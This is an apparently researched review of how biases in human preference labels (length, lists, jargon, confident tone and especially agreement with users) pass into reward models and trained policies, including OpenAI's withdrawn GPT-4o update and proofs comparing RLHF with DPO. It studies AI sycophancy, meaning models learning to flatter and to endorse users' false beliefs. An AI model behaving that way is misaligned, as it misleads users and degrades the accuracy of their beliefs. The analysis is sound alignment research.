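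The answers that users chose were 20% longer than the ones they rejected, and more of them contained lists and bold text. These figures are only correlations, because the two answers usually came from different models, and a model that writes long, well-organised answers may also be more accurate. Zhang and colleagues built 200 controlled pairs for each pattern by removing the pattern from an answer that had it, but they tested only AI judges and reward models on these pairs. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 89.5% of cases and the list version in 76%, which establishes that it is biased toward both.

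The way the judge is asked also seems to matter. In the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 scored answers separately for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and the average score determined the label. The formatting differences were smaller in this dataset, perhaps because these qualities depend less on appearance than a general verdict does.

### People's choices when only one attribute differs

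Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed controlled pairs to both people and models. They studied five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). They tested length, structure and jargon on 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena. They tested sycophancy on 100 generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. They tested vagueness on 100 questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

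GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to add the attribute. To add jargon, for example, it turned advice that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote the altered answer to remove the attribute. The two answers being compared are both rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both.

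Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice was used. The judges were crowdworkers for four of the attributes and three of the paper's authors for vagueness, because the vagueness questions required expertise. Four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data, scored the same pairs. The last column of the table concerns a repair described below.

| Attribute added | People preferred it | Reward models preferred it | Change in conflict after repair, in points (95% interval) |
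|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List structure | about 90% | 89.5% | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | somewhat less than people | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | much less than the models | about 61% | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

People preferred the longer version in only a third of the pairs and the version with jargon in a fifth. They evidently dislike longer answers that add only padding, so the longer answers that win on Chatbot Arena probably win partly on content. People did prefer lists, even when the content stayed the same. However, an isolated attribute is easy to notice, which Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest is one reason people's choices on controlled pairs differed from the labels in ordinary data. An annotator who spots padding in a side-by-side test may still reward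 it when two answers differ in many ways.

Averaged over the five attributes, the reward models conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They conflicted on more than 50% of pairs for jargon and vagueness but only 12.6% for structure. Some of the conflict reflects disagreement among the people. For length, the paper's agreement rates imply that only about one majority in six was unanimous. People and models preferred the sycophantic answer about equally often, but often on different pairs, so they conflicted on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs.

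Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data to find the source of the reward models' preferences. Labels favoured the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. Skywork pools several datasets, some with synthetic pairs, so these percentages are not a clean measure of human preferences. On the controlled pairs, the attributes had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. A reward model can therefore favour an attribute that people dislike in isolation, if that attribute tends to accompany good answers in the training data.

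A few biased examples may be enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison containing bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback, then added controlled pairs in which the formatted answer was always labeled as better. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%, and its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Real annotators are less consistent than these artificial labels, so the same number of human labels would presumably have a weaker effect.

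Bharadwaj and colleagues propose counterfactual data augmentation as a repair. They find training pairs in which neither response has the attribute, have GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and keep the original response as the winner. Further training on 500 to 1,000 such examples per attribute teaches the reward model not to score a bad answer highly just because it has the attribute. Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' and people's preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

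Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance. Conflict rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, where the models' original preference was no stronger than people's. The added examples always discourage the attribute, so they help only when the model's preference for it is stronger than people's. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the models' preference for length to 45.2%, still above the human 33.7%, and for jargon to about 23%, close to the human 20.9%. All the questions were single messages in English, so the results may not apply to long conversations, where flattery has more opportunity to take effect.

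### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known evidence that human labels reward sycophancy, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. A logistic regression on all the features then predicted the human choice correctly for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

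Other things being equal, annotators were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs, and more likely to choose a truthful one. These effects were modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6%. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features when Sharma and colleagues varied the analysis, though it did not always rank first. Their regression adjusts for the other features as GPT-4 judged them, so it provides better evidence than a raw correlation but weaker evidence than a comparison of two responses that differ only in whether they agree with the user.

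Their second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers compared a reply that corrected the user and explained why with a reply that argued persuasively for the misconception. To make the persuasive replies convincing, they used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 drafts. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

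The test measured the crowdworkers' judgement more than their vanity, because they did not hold the misconceptions themselves and so were not flattered by the false replies. They also had no internet access to check the facts. The result still shows a systematic error, because it depends on how persuasive a false answer is.

Later work has confirmed the direction of the effect in ordinary data but found it small and uneven. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which preferred responses were slightly more sycophantic in four datasets. They also examined whether the agreement was deserved. An AI grader, which matched human judgements on about 92% of test items, classified each claim a user made and scored how far each response validated it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the chosen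 response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| Claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Some of the preference for agreement is reasonable, since a response that confirms a true claim is usually better than one that disputes it. But Chatbot Arena users also strongly favoured agreement when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset built to study diverse values across five countries, slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

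Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotator's role explains part of the difference. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, HH-RLHF crowdworkers imagined that they had written the request, and Community Alignment annotators may have thought more explicitly about values. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so this explanation is unproven. They add that even justified agreement could cause harm, because a reward model trained on mostly valid claims may learn to favor agreement in general, including agreement with false claims.

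### Confident tone

A confident tone can please annotators and also keep them from noticing mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, and in simple or technical language. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 5. A second group marked specific faults, such as false statements, and a third rated how assertive and how complex the answers were. The researchers marked errors in a subset of answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

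Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Quality ratings correlated with ratings of assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53).

Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations do not reveal whether assertiveness makes answers seem better or quality makes them seem more assertive. The result on missed errors is firmer because the researchers controlled the tone and had their own error counts. But the cautious instruction affected more than tone. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and although the main analysis excludes refusals, the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

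Two further findings by Hosking and colleagues suggest how such errors arise. They compared quality ratings with a list of ten faults and found that refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. They also showed people questions paired with answers to different questions. People correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although the facts in them were unaffected. A bad overall impression apparently influenced people's judgement of factual accuracy.

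Hosking's team found that complex answers contained fewer factual errors, so people who rated them highly may have been responding to accuracy. But in Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, where jargon was the only difference, people rejected the jargon about four times in five. The two later studies of formatting and style included no human judgments of pairs that differed only in confidence, so the evidence on tone still depends largely on the 2023 experiment.

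### Cognitive biases and labelling conditions

Length, formatting and tone are visible attributes of a response that researchers can measure across thousands of prompts, whereas classical cognitive biases depend on how a particular question leads people to reason. In the Linda problem, an example of the conjunction fallacy, the words "active in the feminist movement" cause an error but would be harmless in most other answers. In anchoring, people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. An annotator who has read that a city has five million inhabitants may then find four million more plausible than one million, even if the first figure was invented. These errors can't be described by a single bonus for an attribute, and researchers such as Horter and colleagues study them with specially constructed datasets.

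Labelling conditions can change which response an annotator chooses, even when the prompt and both responses stay the same. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An annotator who believes the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, while one who expects mistakes will prefer the longer road. In their experiment, priming participants to change their beliefs about an agent's ability significantly changed their preferences. The study concerns agents that act step by step, so it is only indirect evidence about chat assistants.

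D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly a form of survey research, because it elicits, filters and combines people's judgements. Survey researchers have long-standing standards on matters such as whether a question measures the intended concept and which population the respondents represent, and D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current RLHF practice falls short of them. The paper focuses on how developers select raters and instruct them in what counts as good behaviour. A label may therefore reflect the developer's guidelines as much as the rater's taste, and a consistent preference for warm answers could come from either.

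Annotators' psychological state may also bias their labels, though this proposal is more speculative. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people under sustained strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation before any practical advice. The strain could carry over from safety labelling done by the same workers, or arise during preference labelling when prompts concern abuse or self-harm.

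This hypothesis is untested, as its proposers make clear. The public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is no direct evidence that strain has altered preference labels. If 20% of labels came from strained annotators whose choice rate had shifted by 15 percentage points, the overall rate would shift by 3 points. Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. For example, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide only about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

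Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that annotators' preference for validating answers will grow with the time they have spent on distressing material, and that models trained on their labels will show this preference on prompts about grief or loneliness but hardly at all on neutral questions. The hypothesis would lose support if labels remained stable over time after accounting for changes in topic, model version and guidelines. Outsiders cannot test the first prediction because it requires companies' records of individual annotators. Even basic information is scarce. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

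### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

Companies also use feedback from their users to train models, and this feedback can be biased in similar ways. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the model had become too flattering, and the company withdrew the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that month, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

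In a longer account in May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, May 2025).

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers felt before release that OpenAI's updated model was slightly "off", but nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of favourable A/B tests, in which a small share of users receive the new model. Those tests relied partly on thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences. If users reward flattery in their ratings, they will also reward it in A/B tests, so the tests were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

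A thumbs-up is a rating of a single answer by the person the answer flatters, unlike the votes of the independent crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study. The OpenAI episode is therefore more relevant to people's personal taste for agreement. It is weaker evidence of causation, because OpenAI released several changes at once and has not shown how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed.

### When a taste counts as a bias

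People may like lists and warm answers, in which case a reward model that scores them higher has learned a real preference. An attribute counts as biased only if annotators favour it by more than it contributes to quality. For example, a numbered list can improve a recipe by making it easier to follow. If annotators favour the list by as much as it helps, that preference is part of the quality gap.

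Who decides what counts as helpful depends on why developers consult annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between annotators who extend the designers' judgement, those who provide evidence, and those who have authority. If annotators extend the designers' judgement, a preference for warm responses is an error whenever the designers would reject it. If they provide evidence on a matter such as medical accuracy, that preference is an error whenever it leads them away from the accurate answer. If they have authority over how the assistant should behave, outsiders have much less ground to overrule a considered preference.

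The case for calling something a bias is strongest when annotators fail by their own standard. For example, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were trying to find factual errors but overlooked them in confident prose. Controlled pairs test only whether people want an attribute itself or something that usually comes with it. By that test, people seem to want lists for their own sake, but mostly not length. Controlled pairs cannot show whether people would disown a real preference on reflection.

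Repeating a question can at least show whether an annotator has a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels express no opinion because people answer questions they have no view on. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent answers were skewed in particular directions and did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Repeating questions about formatting and warmth would also be informative. Annotators could also judge a pair again after someone points out the padding or flattery, or after they have had time to check the facts. A choice they stick with is better evidence of a preference than a first impression.

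Even a stable preference can cause problems in training. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can add bold text far more easily than it can improve its content, so training on a mild human preference for formatting may produce much more formatting than people wanted.

Preferences can also conflict with people's longer-term interests. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people who talked to sycophantic models became more extreme and more certain in their views, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. They also trusted these models more and considered them less biased, so asking such users whether they are satisfied would not expose the problem. Researchers would get stronger evidence by comparing users' choices with how accurate their beliefs were afterwards, or with whether they still endorsed those choices weeks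 later. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which addresses later endorsement but not the accuracy of users' beliefs.

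## How a labelling bias passes into reward models and policies

The GPT-4o update changed too many things at once for anyone to isolate the effect of biased labels. Shapira and colleagues isolate it mathematically, following the bias from the labels to the reward model and then to the policy. They study sycophancy, but their argument works for any attribute that a response either has or lacks.

The analysis concerns prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. In one test prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think the answer is yes. A response either agrees with the user or corrects them. A policy's sycophancy is its average probability of agreeing on such prompts.

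### From labels to a reward gap

A comparison between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, gives no information about whether annotators favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues therefore look at mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing answer $y_a$ and one correcting answer $y_c$. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds with which the agreeing answer wins:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_a,\,y_c}\left[\log\frac{P(y_a \succ y_c \mid x)}{P(y_c \succ y_a \mid x)}\right]$$

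The average is over agreeing and correcting answers sampled from the reference policy. If annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, $B$ is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$.

The reward gap is the average learned reward of agreeing answers minus that of corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that this gap equals $B$ if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and a reward model that can represent any reward function is trained on unlimited labels. The best-fitting reward difference for any pair is then the log-odds of people's choices, and its average over mixed pairs is both $B$ and the reward gap.

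With $\rho = 1$ and a constant bonus $b$ for agreement, $B$ is the average quality of agreement minus that of correction, plus $b$. If corrections are better by 0.5 on average, a bonus of 1.0 puts agreement ahead by 0.5 in reward, while a bonus of 0.3 reduces the lead of corrections to 0.2.

A biased minority of annotators can reverse the reward model's ranking of two answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* assumes that the reward model fits choice probabilities averaged over annotators in different states. Suppose a correction is better than an agreeing answer by 0.5, and a third of the labels come from annotators who add a bonus of 2 for agreement. These annotators choose the agreeing answer 82% of the time, while the others choose it 38% of the time. The average is 52%, so the reward model scores the agreeing answer slightly higher.

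This kind of bias follows the user's opinion, so annotators could favour agreement even in a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from people who believe a claim and people who doubt it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that $B$ is larger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that person may believe the misconception in the prompt. If so, thumbs-up clicks from users would be riskier than labels from independent crowdworkers, but the paper does not test this.

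### When agreement usually wins but has the lower average reward

Annotators can prefer agreement in most comparisons while the reward gap favours correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers endorse a harmless error and win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the other one in ten endorse something dangerous and win 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. But a 60% win rate has log-odds of only 0.41, while a 1% win rate has log-odds of −4.6, so their weighted average, $B$, is −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that this reversal can occur however close the overall win rate is to 100%.

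Counting how often the agreeing response wins is therefore an unreliable way to audit labels. Estimating $B$ directly is also difficult, because $B$ depends heavily on rare outcomes. For example, win rates of 1% and 0.1% differ by 2.3 in log-odds but by only nine labels in a thousand.

The match between $B$ and the reward gap can also fail if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The paper's counterexample has two agreeing answers, *a* and *b*, and two corrections, *c* and *d*. People choose *b* over *d* 98% of the time, *d* over *c* 94% of the time, and *c* over *b* 64% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The 98% figure makes $B$ positive, at 0.32, although corrections win most comparisons in the other three mixed pairs. But the best-fitting reward model scores agreeing answers 0.07 lower than corrections on average.

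If the misfit is small, a large enough $B$ still guarantees a positive gap. Suppose all actual and predicted win rates in mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average. The gap is then positive whenever $B$ exceeds 0.22, which corresponds to a uniform win rate of about 55.5%.

### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response under the reference policy by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. These multipliers average one under the reference policy, so an attribute becomes more common exactly when the responses that have it tend to get larger multipliers. Shapira and colleagues express this as a covariance. Let $g$ be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not. Then

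$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)$$

An equivalent formula uses the odds of agreeing:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{agree})}{\pi^*(\text{correct})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{agree})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct})}\times\frac{m_a}{m_c}$$

where $m_a$ and $m_c$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's agreeing and correcting answers. The ratio $m_a/m_c$ also fixes the size of the penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase, which the paper derives but does not try out.

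Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and biased labels add a bonus of 1.0 to the learned reward of every agreeing answer, putting it 0.5 ahead of every correction. Training with $\beta = 0.5$ raises agreement to 40%, and training with $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the DPO paper, raises it to 97%. With unbiased labels, corrections would be 0.5 ahead, and agreement would fall to 8% with $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.2% with $\beta = 0.1$.

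The theorem compares the trained policy with the reference policy, so a bias can do harm without meeting the theorem's condition. If corrections are better by 2 and the bias gives agreement a bonus of 1.0, corrections still lead by 1. Training at $\beta = 0.5$ then reduces agreement from 20% to 3.3%, which looks like a success, but unbiased labels would have reduced it to 0.5%.

Shapira and colleagues add that a reference policy that almost never agrees with false beliefs is effectively protected, because the covariance is close to zero. This holds only while the multipliers are moderate. With the reward gap of 0.5, a policy that initially agrees 0.1% of the time ends up agreeing 0.3% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$, but 13% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

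When $\beta$ is large, optimisation is weak, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. If the reference policy agrees with probability $p$, the change in agreement is then approximately

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{\beta}\times \text{reward gap}$$

so its direction depends only on the average reward gap, and hence on the sign of $B$ if the conditions above hold. The paper proves that if the covariance between agreement and reward is positive on average over a set of prompts, agreement rises for every $\beta$ above some threshold. The theorem doesn't give the threshold's value, which depends on the size of the rewards.

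### Rare answers with very high rewards

Under strong optimisation, the average reward gap can mispredict which answers the policy will favour. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, most corrections have a reward of 0, and a few corrections have a much higher reward. Suppose 5% of corrections have a reward of 5, perhaps because they explain the mistake well. The average correction then has a reward of 0.25, so weak optimisation favours agreement. Strong optimisation favours the few high-reward corrections, because $e^{5/\beta}$ grows much faster than $e^{1/\beta}$ as $\beta$ falls.

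Something similar happens with best-of-$N$ sampling, a way of using a reward model without further training. The system draws $N$ answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. For this method, the change in agreement is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g,\; U(y)^{N-1}\big)$$

where $U(y)$ is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. As $N$ grows, $U^{N-1}$ becomes negligible for all but the top-scoring answers. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so doubling every reward would change the KL-regularised policy but not the best-of-$N$ result. The table applies both methods to the example above, with a reference policy that agrees half the time.

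| Method | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% |
| KL-regularised, β = 5 | 53% |
| KL-regularised, β = 1 | 25% |
| KL-regularised, β = 0.5 | 0.7% |
| Best of 4 | 85% |
| Best of 16 | 67% |
| Best of 64 | 20% |

A sample usually contains no excellent correction when $N = 4$, so an agreeing answer scores highest, but it usually contains at least one when $N = 64$.

If the rare high rewards went to agreeing answers instead, a reward model that favours correction on average could produce a very sycophantic policy under strong optimisation. Very high scores may also be errors in the reward model, which is one reason optimising a learned reward too hard can backfire.

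These results assume unlimited labels, a reward model that can take any form, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective. Real reward models and policies have limited capacity and training, which could change the size or even the direction of the effect. The best-of-$N$ formula is less idealised because it describes the selection exactly for any given reward model, provided no two answers tie for first place.

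### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how common positive reward gaps are using SycophancyEval, a collection of factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In one version of the prompts, the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer. In another, the user doubts the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to be accurate and correct the user. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

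Agreeing answers had a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This rate was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so greater size did not help within this range. Corrections scored higher on the other 60 to 70% of prompts.

The second experiment tested whether the gap predicts the direction of change. The researchers separated the prompts with a positive gap from those with a negative gap and applied best-of-$N$ to a different language model. As $N$ grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on the others. A version of the same model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the version without PPO.

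The same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so some match was likely. It was not guaranteed, because the answers used for sorting came from another model under explicit instructions, while the selected answers came from ordinary sampling. The reward gaps are harder to interpret. An instruction to support the user probably also makes answers more encouraging and confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for tone or length, so part of the gap may be a preference for style. Some prompts also contain no false belief to correct, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

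The experiments start with finished reward models and do not measure $B$ in the labels used to train them, so they do not test the step from labels to reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) provides some evidence on that step, though its labels came from an AI judge, Google's Gemma. Its reward model is a weighted sum of named behaviours, so any bias is visible as a weight. Gemma followed a written constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to its preferences still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

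### Why held-out accuracy can hide the damage

Testing on held-out labels from the same annotators can even favour the reward models that have learned their bias. The proof by Shapira and colleagues contains the reason. For a given pair, let $p$ be the probability that annotators choose the first response and $q$ the reward model's prediction. The expected loss on new labels is

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) = h(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

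where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the labels, which is the same for every reward model. The KL term is zero only if the prediction equals the annotators' choice probability, including their bias. A model that had learned the true reward would have a higher test loss than one that had learned the bias as well.

Accuracy has the same defect. Suppose every test pair has a quality gap of 0.5, and exactly one of the two responses has an attribute to which annotators give a bonus of 1.0. The better response has the attribute in 80% of pairs. A reward model that has learned the bias agrees with 77.9% of the labels, while one that scores true quality perfectly agrees with only 73.0%. The biased model therefore scores higher, although it ranks the worse response first in 20% of pairs.

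That fifth matters more after optimisation than in the held-out test. Held-out accuracy weights each kind of pair by its frequency in the dataset, where good answers usually have the attribute. Training a policy on the reward favours high-scoring answers, which can have the attribute but few other merits.

A better test uses pairs in which the worse response has more of the attribute. *BiasReducer* (2026) evaluates reward models on two such sets. In RM-Bench-Hard, the better response always has the plainer style. Arena-StyleConflict contains human votes in which style conflicts with the voter's choice. Because the second set uses people's votes as the correct labels, it can show that a reward model relies on style more than people do, but not that people rely on it too much. A reward model that always preferred the plainer response would score perfectly on RM-Bench-Hard, so a balanced test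 would also include pairs in which the better response is more elaborate.

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human choices on controlled pairs, in which only one attribute differs. Where people are biased even on these pairs, their choices have the same limitation as Arena-StyleConflict.

### Reward models and DPO trained on the same labels

The policy theorem of Shapira and colleagues starts from a separate reward model, but it also applies to DPO if the policy can be any distribution and labels are unlimited. Under those conditions, differences in DPO's implicit reward match the log-odds of the annotators' choices, as a reward model's score differences do, and both methods produce the same policy. If the labels contain a bonus for agreement, the implicit reward contains it too. Skipping the reward model therefore does not protect against this bias, and any difference between the two methods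 must come from limited models, limited data or imperfect optimisation.

In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, an early theoretical study, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) compare RLHF and DPO under such limits. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features and that the logarithm of the policy is, up to a constant for each prompt, a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. With $n$ labels, the statistical error is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for RLHF and $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO. RLHF has the advantage when labels are scarce or the reward is much simpler than the policy.

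Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that no weighted sum of the features can match. Their bound for RLHF then includes an error that more labels do not reduce. For DPO, lowering $\beta$ as the number of labels grows can shrink the corresponding term, provided that the policy class contains the optimal policy. But in this analysis the labels follow the true reward, and the only problem is that the reward model cannot represent it. If the labels contain a directional bias, DPO fits that bias at any value of $\beta$.

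### When one model is too limited

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to models of any form. It assumes exact optimisation and unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward. The result then depends on whether the reward model can express the true reward and whether the policy network can express the optimal policy.

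| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the optimum | Which method does better |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither: both reach the optimal policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Neither, if both can express the same rewards; otherwise it varies |

When only the policy is limited, RLHF first learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO looks for the available policy that best predicts the labels, which may not have the highest reward. This happens in the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues, where DPO lowered the average reward despite perfect labels. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons from the current policy during training, does not always close the gap with RLHF. When only the reward model is limited, RLHF optimises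 a distorted reward, a problem DPO avoids.

Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be more limited than a reward model of the same size. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, whereas the policy writes one token at a time. To choose the first token well, it must account for the rewards of all the answers that could follow.

Experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, tested these predictions using another model's scores as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen. DPO did better when only the last part of the reward model was trained. The experiments are small, with three runs each, but the results match the table.

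With limited labels, a separate reward model may also learn faster than DPO. Shi and colleagues analyse a task with two-token answers in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward of the first token. A reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of order $k\log d/n$ from $n$ labels. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, because its policy must also learn how the first token affects the value of the second. If $d$ is 4,096 and $k$ is 5% of that, close to values they cite from earlier work, DPO's bound is about 2.4 times the reward model's, ignoring unknown constants.

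The practical benefit could be smaller. The $k\log d/n$ rate needs an estimator that is hard to compute, and the efficient alternative is only guaranteed a rate of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. In the large-sample range where the lower bound for DPO applies, that guarantee is too weak to prove an advantage over DPO. However, in an experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 safety labels, reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward as labels became scarcer.

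These results all assume that labels follow the true reward, so they don't address directional bias directly, but they can be applied to it with one substitution. If annotators add a constant bonus, their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the true reward plus the bonus as the reward. The table then shows which method comes closer to the best policy for this biased reward. That method may do worse on true quality.

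A limited reward model could reduce the effect of a labelling bias if it cannot represent the attribute behind the bias. *From Constitutions to Control* makes this argument for reward models built from a list of named behaviours, which are less able to learn a bias that depends on information outside the list. The bias can still enter through a listed behaviour that tends to accompany the attribute. These reward models also miss any useful information outside the list.

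The same caution applies to *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which bounds how far the average reward of a trained policy falls below the optimum. The bound assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy and that the true choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model. It includes the error of the reward model for PPO-based methods and the error in the reference policy for DPO. The error in the reference policy matters when the responses came from a different model than the developer assumed.

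Biased labels can harm DPO as well as PPO, although only the PPO bound includes a term for error in the reward model. That term covers error from any cause, including biased labels. The DPO bound lacks it only because its derivation assumes that labels follow the true reward. Xu and colleagues propose a method that needs either the reference policy or the model of people's preferences to be correct. "Correct" here means accurate about what people choose, so the method would still reproduce a bias that people share.

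### Corrupted labels

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, do allow wrong labels. An adversary inspects the dataset and sets up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels however it likes. Rewards are again weighted sums of known features, and policies have the corresponding log-linear form. Leaving out factors that depend on the features and the size of the rewards, the loss in average reward for both RLHF and DPO is at most of order

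$$\sqrt{\alpha} + \sqrt{d/n}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. More labels shrink the second term but not the first. If the comparisons cover every combination of features well, the first term improves to order $\alpha$ for RLHF, but it still does not vanish. By contrast, when labels flip at random with a known probability, their DPO-style method has an error that approaches zero as labels accumulate.

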